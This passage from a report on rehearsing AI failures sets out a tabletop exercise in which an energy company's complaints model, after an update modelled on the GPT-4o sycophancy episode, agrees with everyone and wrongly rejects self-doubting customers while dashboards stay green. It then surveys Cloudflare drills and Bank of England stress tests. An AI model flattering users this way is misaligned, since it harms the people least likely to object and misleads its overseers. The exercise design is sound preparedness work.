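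The 25 minutes is a guess, which the retailer could replace by timing three shop workers with a spare till, printed instructions and a dummy key. If they took 40 minutes, the help desk would need more than three days, and sending technicians would look much better. The debrief should cover which shops came first and why, and whether anyone kept a copy of the keys that did not depend on the tills' software.

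### A complaints model that agrees with everyone

An energy company uses a hosted model to decide 400 customer complaints each working day. The supplier updates the model after training it partly on users' approval, and for the next three weeks the model agrees with whatever people say.

The exercise takes its mechanism from the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed in about five days. It makes the fault more severe by extending it to three weeks, which is plausible because a complaints department's letters are private. That is still shorter than the 34 days for which Claude Code ran at a lower effort setting. Participants may object that they would have read about the fault in the news, so the facilitator's sheet should explain that the update went only to this supplier's complaints product.

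An agreeable model might uphold too many complaints, and the company would notice the cost. But it also agrees with customers who doubt their own complaints and write that they may have misread the bill, or that it is probably nothing.

| Customers | Complaints per day | Upheld before the update | Upheld after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that the company is at fault | 300 | 120 | 144 |
| Think it may be their own mistake | 100 | 40 | 16 |
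| All | 400 | 160 | 160 |

The dashboard stays green because it accurately reports a total that hasn't changed. If the old decisions were right, the model wrongly rejects 24 complaints a day from the customers least likely to argue. Only the facilitator has these figures at the start of the exercise. A triage model in a clinic could fail the same way by giving low priority to patients who play down their symptoms.

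Day 1 is a Monday, and the session covers a little over three weeks in about three hours.

| Day | Who receives it | Inject | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Head of complaints | Every measure is green, and satisfaction has risen from 78 to 82 per cent | Adapted: users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the model |
| 4 | Team leader | An experienced colleague finds the replies slightly off but can't give an example | Adapted: OpenAI's testers, who said so before launch |
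| 8 | Head of complaints | The finance department suggests letting the model pay refunds of up to £250 without approval | Assumed |
| 11 | Quality manager | All 50 replies in a sample pass the checks on facts, tone and deadlines | Adapted: OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy |
| 15 | Customer service | Two neighbours complained about the same charge; the one who wrote "I may have misread the bill" got no refund | Assumed |
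| 16 | Supplier manager | The supplier has no open incidents and can't reproduce the problem | Adapted: Anthropic, March 2026 |
| 22 | Everyone | The supplier announces that an update made the model too agreeable and that it has restored the old version | Adapted: OpenAI, after 5 days |
| 23 | Head of complaints | Ten people are available to review 6,000 decisions | Assumed |

None of the injects in the complaints scenario comes directly from a case, while three in the payments scenario do. The complaints scenario relies more on the designer's imagination because companies have published much less about how a regression looks from a customer's office.

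Participants can ask for more information at any time, and the facilitator delivers it on the next working day. They might ask to send old complaints through the model again, or to split the results by type of customer. About 50 complaints from self-doubting customers before the update and 50 after it would usually be enough to detect a fall from 40 to 16 per cent, according to the formula for comparing two success rates, whereas a much larger sample of all complaints would not show it. Sorting and counting the 100 complaints would take less than four hours at two minutes each.

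The group must decide on day 4 whether to investigate an uneasy remark, on day 8 whether to give the model more power, and on day 16 whether to keep using it on the supplier's assurance. After day 22, it must choose which of the model's decisions to review first. Reviewing all 6,000 at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Reviewing only the 1,260 rejected complaints from self-doubting customers would take 210 hours and would cover everyone the model wrongly turned down.

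The best measure is the number of people harmed before the group stops relying on the model.

| When the group stops using the model | Complaints wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| End of day 4 | 96 |
| End of day 15 | 264 |
| When the supplier announces the fault | 360 |

Useful debrief questions include:

- What would have had to appear on the dashboard for someone to act in the first week?
- Did rising satisfaction make the group less willing to investigate?
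- Who could have stopped the model without the supplier's agreement?
- How would the company explain the delay to someone it had wrongly refused?

People at an exercise expect something to go wrong, so they will probably be more suspicious than they are at work. Organisers can counter this by giving some groups a sound model, without telling any group which version it has. In the sound version, the uneasy colleague is mistaken and the two neighbours turn out to have different contracts. A group that abandons the model on day 4 then needs about 17 full-time staff to decide 400 complaints a day by hand, at 20 minutes each. Groups that look good in the faulty version only because they distrust everything will do badly in this one, while groups that order the four-hour check will do well in both.

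### What Cloudflare and the banks already rehearse

To prepare for its emergency-access drill of 7 April 2026, which involved more than 200 people, Cloudflare ran exercises for small teams. A new communications team practised writing clear and frequent updates for customers. In Grance and colleagues' terms, this was closer to a functional exercise than a tabletop one, because people practised their actual tasks.

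Cloudflare did not publish results, such as how many engineers got in at the first attempt, so the drill shows that a large company can rehearse in this way but not how much Cloudflare gained from it. The drill also rehearsed a failure that is easy to notice. Emergency access would help engineers repair a classifier that had crashed, but it would not help them detect one that was still running and approving inputs it should reject.

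Banks seem to have practised less than their confidence suggests. According to KPMG (2026), more than nine in ten banking executives say they could withstand a large AI disruption, yet about half have run only one test of such a scenario and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice to banks, so it benefits if they worry that they are unprepared.

In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carry out AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the MPs had in mind market shocks set off by automated systems rather than a supplier's faulty update. They also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach.

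Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and was studying whether AI trading agents might all react to a crisis in the same way. Breeden also pointed to two AI scenarios, both involving attackers, that a group of firms and authorities had already published for banks to use.

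The Bank of England's main tool for this kind of test is the voluntary Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation. The 2026 round covers disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

Available descriptions suggest that the frontier AI scenario planned for 2027 is about attacks. Business Quarter describes its subject as sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, and does not mention faulty updates. That matches the regulators' other statements, such as the May 2026 warning to firms from the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury about what frontier models could do "if used maliciously". The Bank could still include an accident, since the test will also examine how AI-related operational disruption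 affects financial stability.

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was one option for a separate market-wide test, but the Bank had not decided. The concerns were mainly about trading, asset prices and cyber defences.

An accident would fit with past British financial exercises. The sector's 2024 simulation rehearsed an infrastructure failure so serious that everything had to shut down and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. The Bank's 2022 stress test is closer to a behavioural regression, because it asked firms to model a disruption that affected the integrity of payments data. It found that firms need other ways to make payments and ways to reduce the harm to customers, such as giving them credit. The energy company could likewise credit customers while it reviews their complaints.

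Faulty updates also fit the Bank's stated worries. Breeden listed operational risks at AI providers among the Bank's four main concerns about AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between firms. If 20 banks used the same complaints model, they could all start rejecting the same kind of customer in the same week, and no single bank's exercise would reveal that they were all doing it.

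Ideally, the supplier would take part in such a test. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the British government can bring critical suppliers to the financial sector under regulators' oversight by designating them, and the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. An AI provider under that oversight might find it harder to refuse to take part.

The Bank could cover faulty updates within its attack scenario. In its July report, it warned that firms will have to install security fixes faster as AI finds more weaknesses, and that this could cause operational problems if testing can't keep up. The 2027 test could therefore start with an attack that exploits a new weakness. Suppliers would then rush out fixes, one of which would be faulty. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a similar rush. Participants would have to work out which problems came from the attackers and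 which from the faulty fix, and then decide whether to remove the fix even though it was also protecting them.
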